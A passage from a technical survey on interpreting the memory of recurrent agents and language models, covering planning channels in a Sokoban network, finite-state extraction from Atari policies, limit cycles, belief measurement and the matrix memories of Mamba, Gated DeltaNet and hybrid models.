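In the most direct test of whether the path channels serve as memory, the researchers replaced the values in a group of channels at each step with those the network would have computed from a blank state and the previous picture alone. This erased what the channels carried over from earlier moves but left recent computation intact. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because replacing the values in 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

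These figures are relative to the original solve rate, not percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as drops "compared to the original network", and they also report a drop of 100% when the network solves no levels. If the original rate is the 76.6% they give for medium levels, the network still solves about 32% of levels without carried-over path values, 69% without the carried-over values of the other channels, and 45% in the random case. In percentage points, the drops are about 44, 8 and 32. The network can therefore solve about a third of the levels with little more than what it computes afresh from the last two pictures.

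A second test edited the channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent choose a different move.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels alone | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels alone | 53.2% |
| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
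| Agent probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

The two probe figures are best cases because they count an edit as successful if it could produce any one of the alternative directions without an obvious dead end. This is why they are so much higher than the averages of 49.3% and 7.1%. The figures for channel edits also count any alternative move, so the comparison is reasonable, but an inspector who wanted one particular move should expect a lower success rate. The agent-movement channels scored low because they affect the move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included situations in which it was.

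The account also suggested a fix for the network's failures on some large levels, which happen because its paths fade with distance. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, and the network then solved a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, 16 times the area of any level in its training. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and other activations changed erratically. A crude calculation shows why the range is so narrow. If each square passed on 80% of its activation, 3.5% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 54% after the same distance. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows as it travels and a bad path is hard to erase. The real network's gates limit this growth, but both results are consistent with this calculation.

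The same structure appears in four more networks trained with different random seeds. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 channels for planned moves in each, including long-term ones, and the extension kernels looked alike. Most of the networks, though apparently not all, also had the mutual suppression between directions. On the original network, the method's labels for movement channels matched the manual ones imperfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 73.7%.

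The 21 unlabelled channels are the main gap. The researchers think these channels affect moves only through the short-term path channels, because those already predict the next move almost perfectly. This is a good argument about the next move, but it is weaker for the plan, since an unlabelled channel could still influence which route forms. The researchers suspect that some of the unlabelled channels guide the search on difficult levels. They also can't explain what makes the network switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

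### Reading, predicting and editing the plan

Of the three tests for a separate audit, the network does best on the first. Given the labels, an inspector can read the plan from the hidden state without running anything. But the labels came from watching the policy act. As Bush and colleagues point out, the correct label for each square is known only after the episode ends. The automatic method also depends on the policy's behaviour, because it scores each channel by how well it predicts later moves. It must try both signs and several offsets, because in the original network one channel marks downward pushes with negative values at the correct square, while another uses positive values one square to the left. These are harmless relabellings, but an inspector cannot identify them from a single snapshot.

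Predicting behaviour from the state works well once the plan has settled, but less well before then. Early in a level, the memory can hold two competing routes, or two ends of a route that haven't met. The kernels determine how these develop, so predicting the outcome requires running the network or analysing its weights. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other Sokoban models, where a shallower recurrent network seems to compensate for planning less per move by continuing the computation over the next few moves.

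The policy also affects how complete the plan is. The 2024 network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five moves of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and that forcing the network to wait for six steps removes about three quarters of the early circles. Each move lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 and these moves reveal nothing new about the board, but they allow more passes through the network before an irreversible push. This resembles the dual effect in control theory, except that the actions gain computing time instead of information.

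Edits to the network's plan work, but they don't last. When the researchers stopped pushing the 2024 network towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed that. Bush and colleagues reapplied their "never" edits at every step. Unlike the corridor agent, which stored "turn left" and carried it out after the goal had changed, the Sokoban network can see the targets throughout, so it keeps revising its stored plan against the board. Bush and colleagues give examples in which it redraws its routes when walls appear or disappear. Reading the plan therefore shows what the agent will do as long as nothing unexpected happens on the board.

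The deeper obstacle to separation is that the same recurrent weights both store and compute the plan. The kernels that carry a path from one move to the next also lengthen it, prune it and choose between it and competing paths. Multiplying them by 1.2 made the memory fade more slowly and the search reach further, and there is no obvious way to adjust the weights that would do only one of these. The history of the research also suggests that memory and policy are hard to separate. Probes on the hidden state led to the tentative conclusion that the network did not search, and only an analysis of the weights overturned it.

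### From Sokoban to language models

The DRC is unusually easy to study because its state is laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about each square, and because Sokoban plans are easy to describe as pushes and steps. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other architectures and games may produce different algorithms. Their result shows that model-free training can produce a readable plan, and it offers a method for finding one. It gives little reason to expect the same layout in a language model, whose states don't correspond to a board.

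AI agents can already do some of this research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of agents a trained Sokoban network, without web access, and asked whether it forms plans. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had extracted from Bush and colleagues' work. That work may have been in the models' training data, but two other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6 to 19%, so recall is unlikely to explain the whole result. The agents did best at finding what probes could decode and worse at interventions, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends.

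The evidence so far points to scattered planning skills in language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied the open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model activates features for "accountant" before it writes "an", and switching those features off makes "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line could change the rhyme of the second, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The mechanisms differed between tasks, so an inspector who labelled one could not use those labels to read the others.

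Accurately reading a model's state from its activations also doesn't guarantee control over its actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, placed gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small grid world with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, probes on its activations identified without error whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations the probes had not been trained on. Yet editing activations during reasoning gave the researchers only limited control over the next move. When they transplanted written reasoning from a different decision, the move followed the transplanted text.

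## Reducing recurrent policies to finite machines and cycles

Unlike the Sokoban network, most recurrent networks store their memory as a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. Some researchers replace the list with a few discrete states that fit in a diagram. Others study the path that the numbers trace while the agent repeats a task. Both methods start from recordings of the policy running, so the results can depend on the environment as well as on the memory.

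### From hidden vectors to a finite machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned trained policies into finite machines. They ran each policy and recorded its hidden states and the features it extracted from its observations. They then trained two autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, one for the hidden states and one for the features. Each had a bottleneck of units that could only take the values −1, 0 and +1. They inserted the hidden-state autoencoder into the network's memory loop, so that everything carried from one step to the next passed through this discrete code. If reconstruction errors changed the behaviour, they trained the modified network to match the original's action probabilities.

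A bottleneck of 64 such units has 3⁶⁴ possible values, about 3 × 10³⁰, but a network playing the Atari game Pong visited only about 380 of them. Koul and colleagues ran the discretised network again and recorded every transition as an old state, an observation, a new state and an action. These records form a Moore machine, a finite machine in which each state has one action. Finally, they merged equivalent states.

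On artificial tasks with a known smallest machine, the method recovered that machine in 11 of 12 settings. It could also distinguish a task where the agent needs only the current observation from one where it must count steps because the observations carry no information.

Atari games were harder. In Breakout, discretising the network reduced the score from 773 to at most 423. After clearing the first board, the player must press "fire" to continue, and the discretised network never did. Koul and colleagues traced the failure to poor reconstruction of rare situations. A finite machine can therefore match a policy on almost every step and still miss a behaviour that much of the outcome depends on.

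### What merging removes

Two memory states are equivalent if every possible sequence of observations produces the same actions from both. Suppose a corridor agent remembers which side the treasure is on and whether the light above it was red or blue. It has four memory states: left-red, left-blue, right-red and right-blue. In all four, the agent keeps walking while it sees blank walls, but the left and right states must stay separate because they lead to different turns at the junction. Left-red and left-blue lead to the same actions whatever comes next, so they merge, as do right-red and right-blue. The reduced machine has two states, left and right. The network may still store the colour, and a probe might read it, but the reduced machine can't show this.

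The recorded table also has gaps, because it contains only transitions that occurred. The minimisation algorithm treats a gap as compatible with anything. Suppose a recording has four successive states, and the agent presses "up" in states 1 and 2, "down" in state 3 and "fire" in state 4. Screen a leads from state 1 to state 2, screen b from 2 to 3, and screen c from 3 to 4, so no state has more than one successor. States 1 and 2 share an action and have no recorded screen in common, so the algorithm can merge them. Screen a then leads from the merged state back to itself, while screen b leads to state 3. The merger makes a fixed sequence look like a policy that uses the screen to decide when to stop pressing "up".

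This happened on a large scale in the machines that Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) examined in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They counted decision points, the states from which the next state depends on the observation, in policies for seven Atari games and three simpler control tasks. The table shows the results for the smaller of their two bottleneck sizes.

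| Task | States before minimising | Decision points before | States after minimising | Decision points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 16 | 16 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 30 | 30 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
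| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 41 | 41 |

Reducing the finite machine for Pong from 383 states to 3 left its score at the maximum of 21. The smaller machine has one state for each of the three actions available in this setup, so its size may reflect the number of actions rather than the policy's memory. In Boxing, the number of decision points went from 0 to 19, although the policy had not changed.

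The merged states also grouped situations that a person would call different. One state in the reduced Ms. Pac-Man machine covered a screen from early in the game, a quiet moment in the middle, a moment with a ghost close by, and a screen near the end with few rewards left. Someone who labelled the state from one of these screens would mislabel the others.

### Policies that could ignore the screen

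Danesh and colleagues therefore worked with the unmerged machines. They drew each unbranched run of states as a single arrow, which left the decision points visible. In one Pong machine, the main decision point came at the start of each round and led into one of three loops. The screens that produced different loops were almost identical, but the ball started in a slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the policy branched on that difference.

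To test whether such branches mattered, the researchers used what they call functional pruning. At each decision point, they removed the least-used branch and sent the machine down the most-used one. They then replayed the game and restored the branch if the score had dropped by more than a set tolerance. They repeated this for the remaining branches.

In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, so the policies could have played just as well by following a fixed sequence of actions. Danesh and colleagues got the same result with policies from a stronger training algorithm, R2D2. One of these scored 381,000 in Seaquest, compared with 2,580 for the original policy. They compare an unpruned policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a shop by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number, which affects the route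 but not how well the trip goes.

The method gave different results on the control tasks. CartPole and Acrobot each kept two decision points, with sensible rules such as moving the cart according to the pole's speed. Lunar Lander kept 184 of its 195 decision points.

The Atari games were deterministic, which is an important limitation. The same actions always produced the same game, so replaying the actions of a successful run would earn the same score. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this, but reasonably argue that it did not force the networks to learn policies that could do without the screen. Still, the pruning test shows only that these scores did not require the screen. It does not show what the original networks would have done if the game had not unfolded as usual.

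Determinism also explains an apparent contradiction. Koul and colleagues concluded that their Pong policy needed no memory, because each observation led to the same action whatever the previous state. Danesh and colleagues concluded that theirs needed no observations. If the game always unfolds in the same way, either the current screen or the number of steps so far is enough to identify the moment in the game, so a policy could use either one. We cannot tell from the recordings which one it uses, because each screen always appears at the same step.

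In preliminary experiments with randomised Atari games, different episodes shared few discrete states, and the machines were hard to analyse. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the discretisation may have been inadequate, or that the networks may store many fixed sequences and match each new screen to the nearest one.

### Memory and environment as one system

More recent work uses finite machines for verification. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent policy, extract a finite controller that imitates it, and calculate the controller's expected reward exactly. The calculation needs a model of the environment. If s is the environment's state, n the controller's memory state and z the observation, the probability of moving to a new pair (s′, n′) is

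P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) Σₐ δ(a | n, z) T(s′ | s, a),

where η updates the memory, δ chooses the action and T describes how the environment responds. The guarantee covers the extracted controller in that environment. It does not cover the original network, and nobody could derive it from η alone.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, also treat memory and environment as one system, with joint state (s, h), but they keep the continuous hidden state. They gave each agent several attempts at the same maze or game level. Each time an agent solved a maze, it returned to the start with its hidden state intact, so it could use what it had learned about the route.

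Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state traced a closed loop, returning to almost the same values after each attempt. Li, Wu and colleagues found such loops in simple recurrent networks, in GRUs (simpler relatives of the LSTM) and in Mamba, a newer design based on state-space models. The loops appeared under two very different training methods. The researchers identify them as limit cycles, repeating paths to which a system returns after a small disturbance.

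To measure stability, they ran two copies of the system, one with a tiny disturbance, and tracked the distance δ between the two joint states. Their indicator over K steps is

λ = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ log(δₖ₊₁ / δₖ), with k running from 0 to K − 1.

The intermediate distances cancel, so λ depends only on the first and last. A negative λ means the copies moved closer together, and a positive λ means they moved apart. With K = 1,000, the value the researchers used, a λ of −0.01 would mean the distance had shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size.

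The values for trained networks clustered below zero in the three combinations tested: GRUs in mazes, GRUs in the game Jumper, and Mamba in Jumper. Randomly initialised networks had positive values, so training makes a difference. But an untrained network also fails at the task and may never settle into a repeated route, and some of the gap could come from that difference in behaviour.

A system that comes to rest can also have a negative λ, so a negative λ alone does not establish a cycle. The evidence for cycles also includes the closed loops and a short proof. Suppose the observations repeat every T steps and each memory update multiplies the distance between any two hidden states in some region by at most c < 1. One full repetition then multiplies the distance by at most cᵀ, so all hidden states that start in the region converge to a single repeating path. Repeated attempts at the same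 level provide the repeating observations that the proof assumes.

### A loop that memory alone cannot identify

Li, Wu and colleagues also cut the connection between action and observation. They started one network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the same recorded sequence of observations. Many settled into stable loops, but most of these loops produced actions that would not have led to the recorded observations. The researchers call these mismatched loops "ghost orbits". They are stable only while the recording keeps playing, because in the real maze the agent would take a different turn and see something else.

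A ghost orbit and a genuine cycle can look equally stable in the hidden state. Telling them apart requires running the policy's output and checking whether the environment would return the observations that sustain the loop. The same weights also produce different cycles in different mazes, so a limit cycle is a property of the memory, the policy and the environment together.

However, the hidden state does carry useful content of its own. A maze agent usually needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but only about 50 when the researchers started it with a hidden state from an established cycle. The benefit remained when they kept only the directions in the hidden state that correlated best with the shape of the route and randomised the rest, and it disappeared when they randomised only those directions. So the memory stores the route in an identifiable part of its state, but the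 stability of the behaviour depends on the whole loop.

How quickly an agent recovers from a disturbance also depends on the game. In Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or other fish keep moving, disturbed hidden states took much longer to settle. The study covers only tasks that repeat in episodes, and Li, Wu and colleagues expect that continuous tasks may produce different patterns.

### Measuring beliefs in the hidden state

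A finite machine or a cycle shows how memory changes but not which facts it contains. Training affects which facts survive, because a network can merge situations on its own. In *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, El Asri and Trischler (2019) trained small networks in a maze where two places called for the same next move but gave different rewards. With policy-gradient training, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, one type of network failed to learn the best route in 14 of 50 runs and another in 10. In one failed run they tracked, the hidden states for the two places became almost identical. When they changed the rewards so that the two places called for different moves, the failures fell to 0 and 4, respectively.

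Distinguishing such places helps a network predict rewards. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) studied networks trained by Q-learning to estimate the future reward of each action. They measured the mutual information between the hidden states and the correct belief state, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. They could compute the correct belief state because they knew how the environments worked.

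In a T-maze with a corridor of length 50, the belief contains at most 6.67 bits of information, and the best networks captured about 6.5. Across five types of recurrent network, the information captured rose with the reward during training (a correlation of 0.82), and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The pattern also held when the agent's moves were partly random, and in a task where the agent had to climb a mountain using noisy altitude readings.

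However, a high total doesn't show that the network tracks the treasure's side. The maze has 102 possible situations, 51 positions for each of the treasure's two possible sides. Position accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits, and the treasure's side for only one. A network could therefore pass the 5-bit mark by tracking its position perfectly while encoding nothing about the treasure. In a fully deterministic game, a simple step counter would also have high mutual information with the belief, so this evidence is compatible with the Atari policies that could ignore the screen.

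Lambrechts and colleagues also added random quantities that had no effect on the reward. During training, the hidden state's information about these quantities fell while its information about the maze rose. With four such quantities, however, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the maze at the end of training.

These measurements come from each policy's own histories. When the researchers made the agents act more randomly, the hidden states contained less information about the correct beliefs, although training still increased that information. A related problem appears in language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), a probe of Qwen3.5-9B trained on the beliefs for one random process could decode the beliefs for a similar process but did poorly on a dissimilar one.

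A model can make better use of its beliefs even as they become harder to decode. In the grid-world study of gpt-oss-20b, Okcu and colleagues estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action under its decoded belief. Reasoning reduced this loss from 0.467 to 0.268, while the accuracy of decoding the model's location fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

### Choosing a meaning in advance

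Designers can try to impose a meaning on the recurrent state instead of searching for one after training. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a recurrent network whose policy reads two labelled quantities, an estimate μ and its uncertainty Σ. An inspector can examine these quantities directly, but learned functions compute both, and the update equations alone do not force them to match a correct belief.

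In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue that the hidden state needs to carry only the gradient of the value function, because this is the part of the belief on which the best action depends. The value function gives the lowest achievable future cost from each state. Along the best path, its gradient equals what control theory calls the co-state, which measures how much the total future cost would change if the system's state changed slightly.

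The trolley from the LQG example shows how a co-state differs from a belief. Apart from a constant due to noise, the trolley's future cost from position x is 2x². The co-state is the slope of this curve, which is 28 at an estimated position of 7 metres. If effort becomes three times as expensive, the future cost becomes 3x² and the co-state becomes 42. A Kalman filter would store 7 in both cases. An inspector can convert either co-state back to 7 metres, but only if they know the costs the controller is trying to minimise.

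To train a network towards this role, Leeftink and colleagues use a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. They calculate the gradient g of the critic's estimate with respect to the current observation, and add a penalty

‖Wh − g‖²

to the policy's training, where W is a learned matrix. The penalty trains the policy's hidden state h to match the critic's gradient, while the critic itself stays fixed in this calculation.

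Training on reward alone mostly failed to produce co-states. In a simulated stabilisation task, the researchers computed the correct co-states and tried to predict them from the hidden states with a linear model. A linear model given the true state of the system explained 87.0% of the variance, which is the baseline for a memory that tracks the state perfectly and holds nothing else. With reward alone, a GRU matched this baseline, an LSTM reached 72.7%, and only one of the six designs clearly exceeded its baseline. With the added penalty, the GRU reached 95.0%, the LSTM reached 93.2%, and every design except one clearly exceeded its baseline. The penalty also improved the average reward of all three designs tested on two simulated humanoid robots, although one of them gained little.

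These results suggest that training can make the encoding more predictable without separating memory from policy. The matrix W still has to be learned for each network, and the critic's gradient reflects both the reward and the critic's mistakes. In the LQG case, the full memory update written out by Leeftink and colleagues combines the correction from new observations with the effect of the controller's own actions. They conclude that estimation and control "are not two separate stages" in this kind of memory.

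## Reading the matrix memory of state-space and linear-attention models

Some language models have a recurrent memory designed to work as a lookup table. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a key, which acts as an address, and a value, which is the content to store there. A standard transformer keeps every key and value in a cache that grows with the text. A linear-attention model instead adds each pair into a fixed-size matrix. State-space models such as Mamba started from equations for systems that change over time, but recent versions update a matrix in much the same way.

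*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studies a small Qwen model in which each matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. A cache that stores a 128-entry key and a 128-entry value for each token grows by 256 numbers per token, so the matrix takes less memory once the sequence is longer than 64 tokens.

Several released models mix the two kinds of memory. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 69 layers with a matrix memory, 24 attention layers and a context of up to a million tokens. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps all 69 matrix layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has three matrix layers for every attention layer. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) explains that the attention layers retrieve individual tokens directly, which a fixed-size memory can't reproduce exactly. In the team's tests,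 a model with this mixture beat one with attention in every layer on eight of nine benchmarks.

### Storing, reading and correcting

After updating its matrix S, the model reads it with a third vector, the query q. In the simplest version,

S′ = S + k vᵀ

o = Sᵀ q,

where k is the key, v is the value and o is the output. The product k vᵀ is a grid whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of k times the j-th number of v.

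Suppose S starts at zero, and the model stores the value (5, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 10) under the key (0, 1). The matrix is then

S = [ 5 0 ; 0 10 ],

with a semicolon between the rows. The query (1, 0) returns exactly (5, 0), because the two keys are orthogonal and the second value contributes nothing.

Now the model stores (8, 8) under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both earlier keys. Plain addition gives S = [ 9.8 4.8 ; 6.4 16.4 ]. The query (1, 0) now returns (9.8, 4.8) instead of (5, 0). The new key returns (11, 16) instead of (8, 8), because the matrix already returned (3, 8) for that key before the write.

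The delta rule fixes the newest entry by reading the old value first and writing only the difference. Gated DeltaNet, the design in the Qwen models, also lets old content fade:

S̃ = α S

e = v − S̃ᵀ k

S′ = S̃ + β k eᵀ

The model computes two gates, α and β, each between 0 and 1, from the current token. The forget gate α shrinks the whole matrix, and β sets how much of the error e to write. With α = β = 1, the error in the example is (8, 8) − (3, 8) = (5, 0), and the matrix becomes [ 8 0 ; 4 10 ].

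| Query | Value stored under this key | Output after plain addition | Output after the delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5, 0) | (9.8, 4.8) | (8, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 10) | (6.4, 16.4) | (4, 10) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (8, 8) | (11, 16) | (8, 8) |

The delta rule stores the new value exactly but still disturbs older ones. Keys with more dimensions reduce this interference, though 128-dimensional keys allow only 128 mutually orthogonal addresses. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) treat the interference as the main weakness of fixed-size memories and add separate gates for erasing and writing to reduce it.

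Because of interference, an inspector who has only the matrix also can't tell how many facts the model stored, or under which keys. Two writes, (8, 0) under (1, 0) and (4, 10) under (0, 1), would produce the same final matrix as the three writes in the example.

### Rotating the keys and queries

Even a matrix without interference can be relabelled, like a recurrent network's hidden state, without changing any output. Let R be any rotation, and suppose a second model uses the key Rk wherever the first uses k, and the query Rq wherever the first uses q. Its matrix is the sum of the terms Rk vᵀ, which equals RS. Its output is

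(RS)ᵀ (Rq) = Sᵀ RᵀR q = Sᵀ q,

the same as before, because RᵀR is the identity. The gated delta rule doesn't break this symmetry. Both models read the same old value, compute the same error and write it under corresponding keys.

A quarter turn changes the original two-entry matrix from [ 5 0 ; 0 10 ] to [ 0 −10 ; 5 0 ]. The first value is now in the second row, and the second value has changed sign. Anyone reading the rows as if the keys were still (1, 0) and (0, 1) would get both entries wrong, while the second model's queries would return the right values.

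Qwen's and Kimi's designs process each key coordinate separately, so they allow the coordinates to be reordered but not rotated in general. Reordering alone can put the same fact in a different row of the memory matrix.

Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, show that the model's predictions get much worse when writing and reading stop matching. Mamba-3 learns to rotate its state by an amount that depends on the input. The researchers let a 1.5-billion-parameter model process long passages normally, then removed the rotation during the last 100 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 9 times its normal value when they removed the rotation from writing alone, 12 times when they removed it from reading alone, and only about twice when they removed it from both. Removing it from both would still do some damage, because the model had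 built up the earlier part of the state with the rotation in place.

### How Mamba recalls a pair

Someone with the model's weights can undo such disguises, at least in a simple task. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained small Mamba models on lists such as "A 6 B 3 C 7". When a letter appeared again, the model had to return the symbol that had followed it earlier, so the answer to "B" was "3".

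Researchers stripped one-layer models down to their linear parts and worked out how they store and recall pairs of tokens. A short convolution first places each token's vector next to the previous token's, so when "3" follows "B", the model has both together when it writes to memory. It uses "B" as the key and "3" as the value. When "B" returns, the model uses it as a query, which matches the key and retrieves the value, and the output weights turn the value back into a token. Without the convolution, the stripped-down model fails completely.

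A table with a row and a column for each of 1,024 tokens would have more than a million entries. The model instead gives each token a short vector that is nearly orthogonal to the others. Koren and colleagues compare this to hashing, a standard method for storing a large set of possible keys in a small table. Because the vectors are not exactly orthogonal, they introduce small errors, which partly cancel out.

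The researchers checked this account using products of weights rather than individual weights, because a rotation in one layer can cancel a rotation in the next, which changes the individual weights but not these products. The products matched the predicted structure almost exactly. The raw hidden state looked like noise, but when the researchers multiplied it by the model's query weights on one side and its output weights on the other, the stored pairs appeared as marks in a grid of keys and values.

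Their theory also predicts when the memory runs out of room. With keys of length N, values of length D, F stored pairs and a vocabulary of V tokens, the probability of answering a single query correctly is about

Φ( √(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For N = 16, D = 64 and V = 1,024, this gives 97% with 16 pairs and 44% with 64.

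The derivation covers only the simplified linear model. Full Mamba models followed the same curve after the researchers adjusted one constant by hand. The accuracies are the best of several training runs, so they measure what the memory can hold more than what training usually achieves. Pretrained Mamba-2 language models also recalled fewer pairs correctly as the lists grew, but this doesn't establish that they use the same circuit on ordinary text.

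### Raw states as summaries

A probe trained on the raw state, without using the weights, can perform worse than one trained on the layer's outputs. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) tried to use the states of a frozen 130-million-parameter Mamba model as sentence summaries. They averaged the final state's 16 columns into one vector per sentence and trained a small classifier to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The classifier labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, including the 322 that were not, so its correlation with the correct labels was zero. Classifiers that used the layer's outputs reached a correlation of about 0.25.

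The raw vectors for unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means identical directions. The first few numbers in the vectors for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. Wagh and Singh conclude that the learned readout preserves information that a probe can't easily get from the raw state.

However, their results don't show that the raw state lacks content. In a single run, the same kind of vector gave 79.0% accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing gives about 50%. A large component shared by all the vectors could also hide small but useful differences, and normalising each vector separately, as the classifier did, does not remove it.

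The averaging may also be part of the problem. Mamba reads its state by weighting the 16 columns with a query that depends on the current token. Averaging the columns amounts to using one equal-weight query for every sentence. The experiment therefore tested one arbitrary way of reading the matrix, and a probe given all the columns, or the model's own queries, might do better.

### A dictionary of writes

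Young studies individual writes, which avoids having to untangle a full matrix. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Young's version, WriteSAE, learns entries with the same form as a write, the outer product of two vectors. Some entries have recognisable triggers. One activates at punctuation next to the numerals in a list, and another on pieces of newly introduced names.

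To test whether these entries could replace real writes, Young swapped a write in Qwen3.5-0.8B for the most active dictionary entry and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the swap changed the model's predictions less than deleting the write without replacing it.

Deletion is a fairly weak baseline. In one of the three layers tested, the substitute's median distortion was 37% of deletion's, but in the other two it was over 70%. The dictionary is also unstable. When Young retrained it from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the entries closely matched earlier ones, so an inspector would have to label the new entries from scratch.

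The more useful result for an audit is a formula for what a small write does later. If the write has key part a and value part b, it changes a token's score by about

G (a·q) (b·u).

Here q is the query at read time, u is the output direction that raises the token's score, and G is the product of all the forget gates since the write. For example, ten gates of 0.9 give a G of about 0.35. If q is orthogonal to a, the write has no direct effect. The formula ignores erasure by later writes, so it is most accurate when their keys don't overlap with a.

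For eight dictionary entries in one part of the 0.8-billion-parameter model, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in measured effects. In the parts of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and Mamba-2 that Young tested, it was less accurate than always predicting the average effect. Substitution beat deletion in 88% of cases in Mamba-2, using a dictionary trained on that model. In the larger Qwen model it did so in only 48% of cases, even though that model's dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately than the 0.8-billion-parameter model's.

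Young also used the formula to edit the smaller model's memory. For target words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, writing a chosen direction at three consecutive positions, with three times the usual strength, made the word appear in every continuation, up from a third. This group made up a quarter of the trials, and the rate across all four groups was 25%, so no target word from the other three groups appeared. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2. In another layer of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, strengthening dictionary entries that are most active at sentence boundaries cut the number of line breaks by a third.

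Part of the difficulty may be that Mamba spreads its computation widely. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) copied groups of activations from one input to another, and its results indicate that no single group was enough to produce the behaviour.

### Swapping states in hybrid models

Larger swaps give clearer results. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, had models read context, then kept only the attention cache or only the recurrent state before asking a question. The table shows the scores for Qwen3.5-4B.

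| Task | Both memories | Attention cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a short dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Answer in the requested language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Adopt a persona, such as a pirate | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Deleting one memory leaves the model in an unnatural condition, so the researchers also combined memories from two real contexts, each with its own dictionary and its own instruction about which language to use. With the cache from context A and the recurrent state from context B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B always gave the value from A in the language from B. The seven other models did so in most cases, and Falcon-H1-34B had the lowest rate, about 71%.

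With the recurrent state removed, Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language 90% of the time when asked, but it almost never answered ordinary questions in that language. The instruction was still readable from the cache, but following it depended on the recurrent state. An inspector who read only the cache could therefore wrongly expect the model to answer in the requested language.

The recurrent state also produced false memories. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B classified "sleep" as part of lists containing words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream" 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words. The model appears to use the state as a record of the topic more than of the exact words.

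Koren and colleagues' Mamba models could retrieve exact pairs from their recurrent state, so the zero for dictionary lookup does not mean that such memories are generally incapable of it. A hybrid model can use attention for exact lookup and may learn to use its recurrent state for other things. Afendulev and colleagues caution that their experiments show what each memory does, not everything it contains, and leave probing the contents to later work.

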